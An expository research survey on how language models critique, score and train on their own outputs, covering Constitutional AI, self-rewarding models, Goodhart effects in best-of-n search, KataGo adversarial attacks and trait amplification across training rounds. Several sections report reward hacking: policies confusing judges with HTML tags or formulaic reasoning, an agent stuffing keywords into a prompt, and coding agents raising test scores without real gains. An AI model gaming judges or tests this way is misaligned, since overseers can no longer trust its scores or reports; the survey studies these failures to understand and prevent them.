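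Asking a large model directly for a less harmful revision worked about as well as asking it to write a critique first. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were still generally less harmful. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the instruction to remove harm rather than from the critique. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques partly to make the model's reasoning more transparent, but a critique that misdescribes what was wrong with an answer doesn't reliably explain why the model changed it.

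Reinforcement learning also produced unintended changes. With too much training, the model became overly harsh towards people who made harmful requests, or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, it gave overconfident probabilities, close to 0 or 1, and a policy trained on these gave more extreme answers. The team got better results by limiting every probability to between 40% and 60%.

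*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as noisy but not very biased, and AI feedback as having little noise but more bias. Noise tends to average out over many comparisons, but a consistent bias does not, so the policy efficiently learns a flaw in the critic's principles. The paper also reports the objection that many gains from AI feedback may come from using a critic much stronger than the policy. In that case the policy is learning from a better model, and the results are little evidence of whether a model can improve by judging itself.

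### Models that reward themselves

Constitutional AI uses a separate critic and then freezes it. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) removed both restrictions in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. The model had written the justifications in the judging examples, and the researchers kept only the examples whose rankings agreed with human rankings.

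Each later round works as follows:

1. The model writes four answers to each new prompt.
2. The same model scores each answer out of five, three times, and averages the scores.
3. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair.
4. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, makes the model more likely to write the first and less likely to write the second.

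The updated model does both jobs in the next round, although the training data includes no new judging examples. After two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%.

Its judgments also matched human rankings slightly more often after each round, rising from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%. The original judging examples had made a much larger difference, since a model trained without them agreed with people only 65.1% of the time. This is evidence that a model people have taught to judge can keep that ability, and even improve a little, through two rounds of self-training. It does not show what would happen after 20 rounds, and Yuan and colleagues did not test safety.

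Answers also more than doubled in length, so part of the rise in scores may not reflect better quality. The researchers' own small blind comparison, using 50 prompts, still favoured the later models. Gains in mathematics and reasoning were small, which fits the earlier results on self-correction.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) deliberately tries to improve the judge. The same model takes on a third role, as meta-judge of its own judgments. For each prompt, the method finds the answer whose scores varied most across 11 judgments. The meta-judge compares these judgments in pairs and picks the more accurate one in each pair. The model then trains on the best and worst judgments, as well as on pairs of answers. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised the win rate from 22.9% to 39.4% in four rounds, compared with 35.5% for self-rewarding without a meta-judge under the same conditions.

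The judge gave higher scores to longer answers. The meta-judge likewise gave higher scores to longer judgments, so adding another layer of self-critique repeated the bias instead of removing it. The researchers wrote rules to counter this, such as choosing the shortest answer among those with nearly equal scores. Without that rule, answers grew longer each round.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves convergence guarantees for an even simpler critic, which rewards each answer with the log-probability the model assigns to it. This critic has no information beyond the model's own preferences, so training on its rewards makes the model more likely to give answers it already favored, whether or not they are correct.

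These methods also differ in where the critique's effects end up, and so in how long a mistake by the critic can last:

| Method | What the loop feeds back | Where it goes | Does the critic change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | Written feedback | Context of the next draft | No |
| Reflexion | Notes on failed attempts | Memory for later attempts | No |
| Constitutional AI, supervised phase | Revised answers | Weights of a new model | No |
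| Constitutional AI, reinforcement learning phase | Preference model's scores | Policy's weights | No, frozen after its initial training |
| Self-rewarding | Pairs of answers | Weights shared by policy and critic | Yes, as a side effect |
| Meta-rewarding | Pairs of answers and of judgments | Weights shared by policy and critic | Yes, deliberately |

### Shared blind spots

A critic's overall accuracy does not determine how useful it is. Suppose a policy answers 100 questions and gets 30 wrong. Of those errors, 18 come from the misconception that a 20% price cut followed by a 20% rise restores the original price, and the other 12 are careless slips.

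Two critics check the answers, and each judges 80% of them correctly. The first critic's errors are independent of the policy's, so it misjudges one in five right answers and one in five wrong ones. The second critic catches all 12 slips and rarely rejects a right answer, but it shares the policy's misconception about prices.

| | Independent errors | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved, out of 70 | 56 | 68 |
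| Wrong answers approved, out of 30 | 6 | 18 |
| Correct verdicts, out of 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Share of approved answers that are right | 90% | 79% |

A second check widens the difference. If another critic with independent errors reviews the 62 answers that the first one approved, about 45 right answers and one wrong answer remain. Asking the critic with the blind spot again changes little, because it will approve the same 18 wrong answers. Averaging its judgments, whether three or 11, reduces random error but does not correct a shared misconception.

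The blind spot can also grow through training. The second critic approves 86 of the policy's 100 answers, including all 18 that are wrong about prices. If the policy trains on the approved answers, its training data are more accurate overall than its original output (79% against 70%) but contain a larger share of price mistakes (21% against 18%). A team that tracked only overall accuracy would see an improvement and miss the increase in price mistakes.

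Chen and colleagues describe research on self-rewarding reinforcement learning, which found that a reward based on the model's confidence systematically overrates confident mistakes. Training then reinforces the errors the model makes with the most confidence. Tests that a model writes for its own code can have a similar flaw, because they may contain the same misunderstanding as the code.

*Composition, Not Conversation* measured a related problem, self-preference bias, in which a judge favours its own output. Chen and colleagues cite early measurements in which judge models agreed with people about 80% of the time but also favoured long answers, answers in certain positions and their own output.

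When every candidate comes from the same model, a judge cannot favour itself over a rival, but it may still favour the answers most typical of it. A study of literary translation, also described by Chen and colleagues, supports this possibility. Across nine models and seven language pairs, revision mostly improved fluency, style and terminology, with smaller and less consistent gains in faithfulness to the original. Revised translations moved towards the reviser's usual way of writing instead of correcting the draft's errors. Training a model on such revisions could strengthen its habits even if each revision looked like a modest improvement.

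Repeated self-critique can also run out of things to add. In the Mirror Loop study, models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside information. The amount of new information per revision fell by 55%, and the models increasingly reworded what they already had. A single outside check in the third round was enough to raise the amount of new information again.

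### Trained self-correction and self-verification

Since 2023, researchers have mostly stopped relying on models to correct their answers without outside help. In their July 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues found that nearly all new systems for revising answers base their critiques on something external, such as a program's output, a retrieved document or a formal solver. Unaided self-correction still seems somewhat useful for rechecking explicit requirements, such as a list of words to include, but less so for open-ended reasoning.

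Another approach is to train the ability to revise. ThinkTwice, a 2026 method, alternates between training a model to solve problems and training it to refine its solutions, and rewards both according to whether the final answer is correct. A revision that spoils a right answer earns no reward, so training should reduce b as well as raise f, in the notation above. Although the model no longer needs the correct answers once training ends, it learned to revise by being scored against them.

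Self-Verified Distillation goes further by using no correct answers, tools or stronger teacher. A model answers unlabelled questions, checks its own candidates, and trains on those that pass. This improved performance in mathematics, science and coding, so an outside signal is evidently not always necessary. The result fits the condition for a useful critique, since a model may be able to recognise a sound solution more reliably than it can produce one. Other researchers train the verifier, which helps only if the new verifier avoids the old one's errors.

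Frequent self-checking in long reasoning is not evidence that the checking works. Chen and colleagues report that incorrect solutions contain more unproductive self-reflection than correct ones of the same length. In evaluations, gains attributed to feedback can instead come from trying again, fixing the format of an answer or using more computation. To separate these effects, recent experiments on code repair compare real feedback with placebo feedback.

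Almost all of this evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers. It is much harder to determine whether a reply is too flattering or a plan too risky, and there is less reason to expect a model's self-critique to be reliable on such questions. SoundnessBench tested a different hard-to-check judgment by giving twelve leading models 1,099 research proposals whose soundness expert reviewers had already rated. The models were consistently too optimistic, so a loop that used them to choose its own research projects would approve too many weak ones.

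## How search exploits a critic's mistakes

A critic can rate most answers accurately and still overrate the one it ranks highest. An answer can reach the top because it is good or because the critic overrates it, and a search that compares more candidates is more likely to find one the critic badly overrates. So even if a critic's errors average zero across all answers, it will tend to overrate the answers the loop keeps.

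### Why the winner is overrated

Suppose a critic gives an answer the score S = Q + E, where Q is the answer's true quality and E is the critic's error. Q and E are independent, and each has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so S has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

The policy writes 16 answers and the search keeps the one with the highest score. On average, the largest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.5. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so the winner's expected quality and expected error are each about 1.25.

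| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Quality with a perfect critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Search is still worthwhile here, since it achieves about 71% of the improvement it would with a perfect critic. But anyone who relies on the scores will think the search is twice as effective as it is, and the overestimate grows with the number of candidates. A second critic with independent errors would reveal the overestimate, because it would give the winner of 16 candidates an average score of only 1.25.

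*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

### Goodhart's law and heavy tails

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". When search optimizes for a critic's score, the damage depends on the critic's errors.

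For normally distributed quality and error, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive the share of a very high score that reflects true quality:

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Here a is the variance of quality, b is the variance of the error, and c is their covariance. In the example above, a and b are 1 and c is 0, so the share is one half. If the error's variance rises to 4, the share falls to one fifth. If the critic also tends to overrate worse answers, c is negative. With b = 4 and c = −1.5, the share is −1/4, so higher scores go with lower quality. A critic that overrates confident bluffing might behave like this.

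Extreme values are very rare in a normal distribution, which has light tails, but common enough to dominate in a heavy-tailed one. Suppose one answer in 1,000 triggers a fault in the critic that adds a random bonus of between 100 and 1,000 points. Fewer than 2% of batches of 16 will contain such an answer, but a batch of 10,000 almost certainly will, and the answer with the largest bonus will win. Because the bonus is unrelated to quality, the winner will be about as good as an answer picked at random.

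In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this result. If errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, raising the score required for selection eventually leaves no gain in expected quality. If the errors have sufficiently light tails and quality has no upper limit, expected quality keeps rising.

Kwa and colleagues also show that heavy tails can defeat a common safeguard. Developers often penalise a policy for its KL divergence from the original model, a measure of how much its outputs have changed. When scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no penalty by producing an enormously overrated answer on very rare occasions.

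*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example of the strong form in which the largest errors go to the worst answers, and expected quality falls towards its minimum as selection becomes stricter. Quality falls faster in this example when the error's tail is somewhat lighter. The effect of selection therefore depends on whether error is independent of quality, as well as on the tail.

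It is unclear how often real critics meet the conditions for the catastrophic case. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models on tens of thousands of sequences, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. Even a deliberate search for high-scoring text reached only modest scores, using text that a normal language model would almost never write. But Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice, so light tails alone do not make a critic safe.

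### More search, worse answers

Experiments confirm that too much search can make answers worse. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small Llama model write up to 512 answers to each problem and a reward model choose among them. On school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On varied reasoning puzzles, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

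Their explanation is that a reward model is reliable only on typical answers, and a large search finds unusual ones. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When it predicted poorly, the answer was probably unusual, so they lowered that answer's score. This raised accuracy with 512 candidates to 81.1% on the mathematics problems and 11.0% on the puzzles. On the puzzles, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer raised accuracy further, to 22.1%, so the reward model's scores were lowering accuracy there.

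Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for best-of-n selection and several similar methods, expected quality changes direction at most once as search increases. Their theorem allows quality to rise throughout, although they describe reward hacking as inevitable. If quality peaks, developers can find the peak with a sample of answers whose true quality they know. A softer selection rule, which usually but not always picks a high-scoring answer, can also help. In a simulation where the critic misjudged only the top 5% of answers, with about 50 candidates or more, this rule improved expected quality by 10% over always taking the highest score.

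*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimisation becomes harmful, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a limit on optimisation. The method from Khalaf and colleagues is a partial answer, because it finds that point for a fixed policy and critic. But a training loop changes the policy every round, so developers would have to keep repeating the calibration. For traits such as flattery, they may also have no reliable measure of true quality to calibrate against. Maier and colleagues also claim that strong optimisation plausibly makes things worse by default. This claim has less support, because it depends on assumptions about errors that researchers have not established for real critics.

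A critic can also mislead search by underrating good candidates. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) studied searches that build solutions step by step and discard partial solutions with low scores. It measured how often at least one finished solution was correct. Search guided by a critic did better than unguided sampling with one finished solution per problem but worse with 32, by about 20 percentage points in one test on competition mathematics. In 77–89% of failed searches, the critic had at some step discarded every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer.

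The gap was widest on hard problems unlike those in the critic's training data, which is where search would be most useful. But this comparison somewhat overstates how well unguided sampling works, because someone still has to identify the correct solution among the 32.

### What happens when the policy learns from the winners

Training a policy on the outputs a critic scores highest can teach it the critic's errors. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a judge's score into true reward, bias and noise. A policy can learn to exploit the bias, such as a preference for long or flattering answers, but not the noise.

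Suppose bias and noise each account for half the variance of the error in the best-of-16 example. The winner's 1.25 of error is then about 0.62 bias and 0.62 noise. A policy that learns to write answers just like the winners gains 1.25 in quality and 0.62 in bias, and the next search starts from there. Quality may eventually stop rising, since a correct answer to a mathematics problem cannot become more correct. After that, answers can still become longer or more flattering, and any further rise in the score is bias.

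A co-trained critic may learn to confirm its own mistakes. Suppose half of a policy's answers cite an expert, and the critic slightly overrates such answers, so that 65% of the winners contain a citation. If the critic then trains to tell winners from losers, it will learn that citations are a sign of quality. Its preference for them grows stronger, although nobody outside the loop has checked whether the cited answers are better. (A loop can also strengthen a value that the critic scores exactly as its designers intended, which is a separate effect.)

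*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that a model trained by an AI judge inherits the judge's blind spots and exaggerates them. Differences of degree in the judge become rules in the trained model, and doubts shared by several judges become outright refusals. Using a jury of judges did not remove the problem, perhaps because the judges make the same mistakes.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model earned reward when an evaluator gave favourable answers to questions about the model's solutions. Accuracy improved at first, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write formulaic reasoning that led the evaluator to approve wrong solutions. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

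A judge can be manipulated even when it has the correct answers. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small judge model had the correct answer to every mathematics problem. The policy still raised its scores by adding excessive brackets and HTML tags that confused the judge, and the policy's accuracy on test problems peaked early.

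### AlphaZero's contradictory predictions

Simple games make a critic's errors easier to study because researchers can calculate the correct value of every position. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, 4×4 tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. They found positions where the policy favoured a winning move while the value estimate confidently predicted a loss.

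AlphaZero's training objective allows this, because it has separate terms for the policy and the value estimate and nothing requires the two to agree. To measure the disagreement, Grupen and colleagues derived a second set of move probabilities from the value estimates of the positions that each move would lead to. They then calculated the KL divergence between the two sets:

D = Σₐ πₚ(a) log [πₚ(a) / πᵥ(a)]

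Here πₚ(a) is the probability that AlphaZero's usual search gives to move a, and πᵥ(a) is the probability based on the value estimates. D is zero when the two distributions match exactly.

Search hid the contradictions by combining many predictions before choosing a move, so AlphaZero could play tic-tac-toe optimally despite large errors in its value estimates. Those errors were worst in positions it had rarely or never reached in training. Its results therefore did not reveal the errors, and games that avoided the misjudged positions could not correct them.

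To find more such positions, the researchers made AlphaZero repeatedly play the move it rated lowest. This uncovered more than 10,000 badly misjudged endgame positions in 4×4 tic-tac-toe and more than 50,000 in Connect Four.

VISA-VIS changes training in two ways to correct the critic's mistakes. It sometimes chooses moves using the value estimates instead of the search, so the program reaches positions that the estimates wrongly favour and the game's result can correct those estimates. It also rotates each position, mirrors it or swaps its colours, and adds to the training data the version whose value estimate differs most from the original's.

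| Positions found by the adversarial test | AlphaZero | VISA-VIS |
|---|---|---|
| 4×4 tic-tac-toe: policy–value disagreement | 1.41 | 0.327 |
| 4×4 tic-tac-toe: average value error | 2.63 | 1.20 |
| Connect Four: policy–value disagreement | 0.975 | 0.425 |
| Connect Four: average value error | 2.36 | 1.29 |

Disagreement fell by 76% in 4×4 tic-tac-toe and 56.5% in Connect Four, without slowing training. These comparisons probably favour VISA-VIS, because the researchers chose positions where AlphaZero had made errors, and some of those errors would have disappeared in any newly trained model. Disagreement also fell by half in ordinary tic-tac-toe, where the results avoid this problem because they cover every legal position. Even so, the average errors in the table remained above 1, the researchers' threshold for a seriously wrong prediction.

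A follow-up, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), found that VISA-VIS also produced a much better, though still not optimal, policy when the program played without search. More recent work suggests that search does not always hide the network's weaknesses. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, ordinary AlphaZero played strongly but could not consistently play the optimal moves in Connect Four or in Chomp, another solved game. Training the policy on moves from a perfect solver gave perfect play in Chomp and nearly perfect play in Connect Four, but no such solver exists for most problems.

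### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

A program can learn from millions of games with correct results and still have a serious blind spot. KataGo, a superhuman Go program, learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained to beat it. They won more than 97% of their games when KataGo was searching enough to play at a superhuman level, although they lost to human amateurs. Training them took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

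The most effective strategy is the cyclic attack. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that KataGo misses many chances to save its stones and still predicts with confidence that it will win long after its loss has become irreversible. The strategy also beats other leading Go programs, and human experts can learn to use it.

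Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Training on examples of the attack.** KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from positions that featured the cyclic attack. The updated program stopped losing to the original attacker, but a retrained attacker won 56% of games even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move. Another attacker found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games at 512 simulations.
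- **Repeated attack and defence.** Over nine rounds, the researchers trained an attacker to beat the program and then trained the program to resist it. The final program beat all the earlier attackers, but a new one won 81% of games at 512 simulations, using less than 5% of the program's training computation. More search helped here, and at 4,096 simulations the same attacker won only 4%.
- **A different kind of network.** The researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a transformer. A retrained attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 simulations.

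One cyclic attack had succeeded 70% of the time on average. *ResTNet* (2024) describes a hybrid of the two kinds of network that significantly reduced this rate. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes fairly few resources, but that none of their defences reliably stops newly trained attackers.

Researchers suspect that self-play causes these mistakes, because a program that only faces a copy of itself may never explore the positions that would expose them. Nobody has confirmed this yet. If they are right, this shows a limit of anchors. The rules of Go gave KataGo a correct result for every game it played, but they could not correct its judgment of positions that those games never reached.

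### When a model revises and scores its own work

A model can also exploit its own scoring without any training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to edit 23 college application essays. One copy of the model, the judge, gave feedback and a score out of ten, and another copy, the author, revised the essay. The two copies repeated this five times. Human readers then rated the essays against the same criteria, and each reader saw at most one version from any revision sequence.

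With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human ratings. Human ratings improved for grammar and punctuation but levelled off or fell for depth, detail and style.

The team also had a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 score each essay without seeing the earlier drafts or feedback, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. Because all the copies had the same weights, the inflation must have come largely from the conversation history, not just from a model judging its own writing.

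Three conditions made the problem worse:

- **Shared history.** When the author and judge saw the same number of earlier drafts, the judge's scores diverged from the human ratings. When one saw more drafts than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant.
- **A longer shared history.** The gap was larger when both saw three earlier drafts than when both saw one.
- **A weaker model.** GPT-4 also gave inflated scores, but less so, and human ratings of its later drafts rose.

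The experiment was small and used old models, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current systems. Still, it suggests that judging each draft in a fresh conversation is an easy precaution.

Similar problems have appeared in newer agents that repeatedly edit code or prompts. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which agents repeatedly optimised code against a test that took little compute to run. In 73.8% of attempts to speed up code for graphics chips, and 46.8% of attempts on a set of algorithm problems, the test score improved but performance on the real task did not.

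*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent that rewrote a prompt to get better scores from a judge model. The agent found that certain keywords raised the scores, so it added a standard introduction full of them to every explanation. The scores rose, but the explanations were no better.

The developers had the same problem when they tuned the judge. They adjusted its instructions until it agreed with human labels on 80% of a small set of examples, but it agreed on only 51.9% of the full set. They had chosen instructions that happened to work on those few examples, much as a search chooses answers that its critic happens to score highly.

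## How choosing its own training data changes a model's values

A critic can change a model's values without making any mistakes. Suppose the critic correctly picks the most helpful answers to questions about money, and these happen to be slightly bolder than the rest. The model trains on them and writes bolder answers in the next round, and the critic then picks from those. How far the model moves in a round depends on how much its answers vary in boldness and how closely the critic's choices track boldness, as in the equation animal breeders use to predict the effects of selection.

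### The breeder's equation

Suppose a farmer's chickens weigh 2.0 kg on average, and the farmer breeds only from the heaviest, which average 2.5 kg. The gap of 0.5 kg is the selection differential, S. The next generation won't average 2.5 kg, because some of the parents were heavy for reasons their chicks don't inherit, such as getting more feed. If the heritability, h², is 0.4, the chicks keep 40% of the gap and average 2.2 kg. The change in the average, R, is therefore:

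R = h² × S

*The 'algebra of evolution'*, a paper on body mass in wild birds, warns that this equation relies on demanding assumptions. Either the trait must affect which animals breed, or the calculation must cover every related trait that does. Farmers can often meet this condition because they choose which animals breed.

A training loop resembles selective breeding on a farm, since a judge chooses which answers the model learns from, but the judge may not be choosing for the trait that researchers are tracking. For example, researchers may be tracking boldness while the judge rewards confident writing. Bold answers tend to sound confident, so the judge favours them. If the model's cautious answers later sound just as confident, the judge will stop favouring bold ones even though its standard hasn't changed.

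### One round of selection

*Value dynamics*, a five-week project published in July 2026, applies the breeder's equation to language models. It first fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, either to take risks or to write insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six candidate answers to every prompt. A judge compared each candidate with an alternative answer and kept the two it rated highest. The model then trained on the kept answers, and the project measured the trait again on held-out prompts. The runs differed in their judges and in where the candidates and alternatives came from.

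The project predicts the change in one round from two measurements:

change ≈ spread × agreement

Spread is the standard deviation of the trait among the six candidates. Agreement is the correlation between the trait and the judge's preferences, and runs from −1 to +1. The project calculates both for each prompt and then averages the results across prompts.

Suppose two of six answers accept a gamble, so the average is 0.33 and the spread is 0.47. The judge ranks one of the gambles first and the other fourth, which gives an agreement of 0.41. The formula predicts that the average will rise by 0.47 × 0.41, or about 0.19. The judge keeps one gamble and one safe answer, which average 0.50, so the actual rise is 0.17. The prediction for a single pool of six can be off by much more than this, but the errors tend to cancel over many prompts.

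Unlike the breeder's equation, this formula has no heritability term. This amounts to assuming a heritability of 1, meaning that the retrained model will show the trait exactly as much as the kept answers did.

The formula also leaves out how selective the judge is. For normally distributed scores, the average of the best two out of six is about 0.95 standard deviations above the mean, which is close enough to 1 to ignore. Other loops would need to multiply by a correction factor, which is about 0.70 for keeping the best three of six and 1.77 for keeping only the best of 16. With the same spread and agreement, the best-of-16 loop would therefore move a trait about two and a half times as fast as the three-of-six loop.

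### An idealised run

Suppose a model accepts 30% of gambles and the judge's agreement with risk-taking is 0.3. This is a weak preference, since risk-taking accounts for only 9% of the variation in the judge's scores. For a yes-or-no trait with average p, the spread can be at most √(p(1 − p)). With the largest possible spread in every round, the trait changes as follows (figures rounded):

| Round | Trait before | Largest possible spread | Change | Trait after |
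|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.46 | +0.14 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.50 | +0.15 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.49 | +0.15 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.44 | +0.13 | 0.87 |

In four rounds, a weak preference turns a cautious model into one that accepts nearly nine in ten gambles. The changes shrink as the trait approaches 1 because there are fewer safe answers left to reject. The formula is only an approximation, and by the sixth round it puts the trait slightly above 1, which is impossible.

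The real spread is smaller than this, mainly because the judge compares answers to the same prompt. A model could average 0.30 by always gambling on 30% of the prompts and never on the others. Its six answers to any one prompt would all agree, so the spread would be zero and the judge would have nothing to choose between. A less extreme model might gamble 5% of the time on half the prompts and 55% on the rest, which gives an average spread of about 0.36 instead of 0.46.

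Small pools reduce spread further. Even if the model gambled 30% of the time on every prompt, about 12% of its six-answer pools would contain no gamble. Repeated training can also make a model's answers more alike. If the spread stayed at half the maximum, the trait would reach 0.59 after four rounds instead of 0.87.

### How well the formula predicts real runs

Across 367 rounds, the product of spread and agreement accounted for 80% of the variation in how far the kept answers differed from the full pool (R² = 0.80). Part of this fit is expected, because the spread, the agreement and the kept answers all come from the same candidates. The result shows that spread and agreement summarise the judge's choices well, but not that the model will follow those choices.

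A separate test checked this by predicting that each model's next score would equal the average score of the answers the judge had kept. Over 340 rounds, this prediction was off by an average of 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.128 for predicting no change. The rule has no adjustable parameters, so it was not tuned to these results, but it leaves much of the change in scores within a single round unexplained.

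Forecasts of whole runs did better. Using only first-round measurements, they predicted final scores with an average error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 when assuming no change. The error grew slowly, from 0.100 one round ahead to 0.130 four rounds ahead.

However, a forecast of "no change" is easy to beat when traits move this far. The final scores had a standard deviation of 0.370, compared with 0.29 for scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, which suggests that many runs ended near the top or bottom of the scale. A forecaster who knew only whether agreement was positive or negative, and guessed a very high or very low score to match, might also have done fairly well.

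The project also simulated runs with random error in the trait measurements, the judge's choices and the training. The simulated runs changed direction about as often as the real ones (1.22 times per run versus 1.20), and their final scores were similarly spread out. The simulation's 80% ranges contained 89% of the real final scores, so they were slightly too wide.

### When agreement changes during a run

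Most of the remaining forecast error came from assuming that a judge's agreement would stay at its first-round level. Agreement shifted as training changed the answers, and these shifts were enough to make runs diverge even when they differed only by random seed.

Agreement close to zero makes such a split more likely. Suppose a judge scores detailed answers higher, and bold and cautious answers start out equally detailed. In one run, a few of the bold answers happen to contain more detail, so the judge keeps them and the model learns to write detailed, bold answers. In another run, a few of the cautious answers happen to contain more detail, and the model learns to write detailed, cautious ones. The judge applies the same standard in both runs but ends up rewarding boldness in the first and caution in the second.

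The project tried to redirect two runs already under way. In one, the model's answers had become so similar that the trait had stopped changing. Adding answers from the original model restored the spread, and the trait again shifted in the direction the judge favoured. In the other, risk-taking had risen almost to the top of the scale. The project replaced the judge with a rule that always preferred the least risky answer, which set agreement to −1, and risk-taking fell.

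Both results fit the formula, but each comes from a single run. The first also shows that a more varied pool is not always safer, because it gives a biased judge a wider range of options to choose from.

### Why change slows down

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove a related result for any model that retrains on chosen outputs. Their main example is image generation. Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and the user enlarges a favourite. The enlarged pictures enter a public dataset called JourneyDB, which developers can use to train later models, so users select possible training data without intending to train anything.

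In the proof, a person sees K outputs and is more likely to pick those with a higher weight, w. The next model learns the distribution of the picked outputs exactly. If w\* is the highest weight that the first model's outputs can reach, then:

average w next round ≥ average w now + ((K − 1)/K) × (variance of w) / w\*

The guaranteed gain is proportional to the variance. As the better outputs become more common, the variance shrinks to zero, and so do the gains. *Value dynamics* found the same pattern, with traits changing most in the first rounds and then levelling off.

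The process ends at the first model's own distribution, restricted to its highest-rated outputs. In this idealised setting, selection can make a rare kind of answer universal but cannot produce a kind that the first model would never have written. Real fine-tuning can also produce new behaviour, because a model can generalise from its training examples.

Ferbach and colleagues also connect selection to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually penalises a model for moving away from its starting point. With a very large number of candidates, t rounds of selection have the same effect as reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength 1/t. Ten rounds correspond to a penalty of 0.1 and a hundred rounds to 0.01. A loop that looks gentle in each round can therefore end up where a single, much more aggressive training run would have taken it. (Mixing real data into every round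 limits how far the model can move.)

The direction of change depends on a correlation here too. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) examines the case where some of the people choosing outputs are malicious. If the weights behind the choices still correlate positively with what users want, the model continues to improve for users. If they don't, its quality may oscillate or move away from the best achievable level. In *Value dynamics*, the sign of agreement similarly determines the direction of change.

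### Training on answers that nobody selected

With no judge, agreement is zero, and the formula predicts that a trait will not change. Roe and colleagues tested this case on a larger scale. "Idempotent", in their paper's title, describes an operation that has no further effect when repeated.

The researchers gave models one of seven traits: mystical bliss, superstitious faith in luck, hopelessness, flattery, contempt for humanity, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and a general "misalignment" learned from reckless financial advice. Each model then produced training data for the next. GPT-4o mini scored the answers to 12 test questions per trait on a scale of 1 to 100. The researchers counted a run as amplification if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above that of the first model with the trait.

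The team compared training on chat answers, on free-form documents and, using DPO, on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Depending on the run, each cycle started from either the original model, which had never been given the trait training, or the model from the previous cycle.

| Training data | Each cycle starts from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chat answers | Original model | Traits mostly persisted or decayed, with rare growth |
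| Documents | Original model | 12 of 270 runs showed amplification |
| Documents | Previous model | No clear amplification |
| Preference pairs | Original model | Little growth, even with more aggressive training |
| Preference pairs | Previous model | Strong growth for luck and bliss, moderate for contempt, very little for misalignment |

The rare cases of growth without preference pairs were fragile. The luck trait grew with 24 examples to establish it and 40 answers per cycle, but with 26 examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. Larger datasets did not produce more growth. With 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, bliss stayed roughly level, and in some runs it persisted for 20 cycles.

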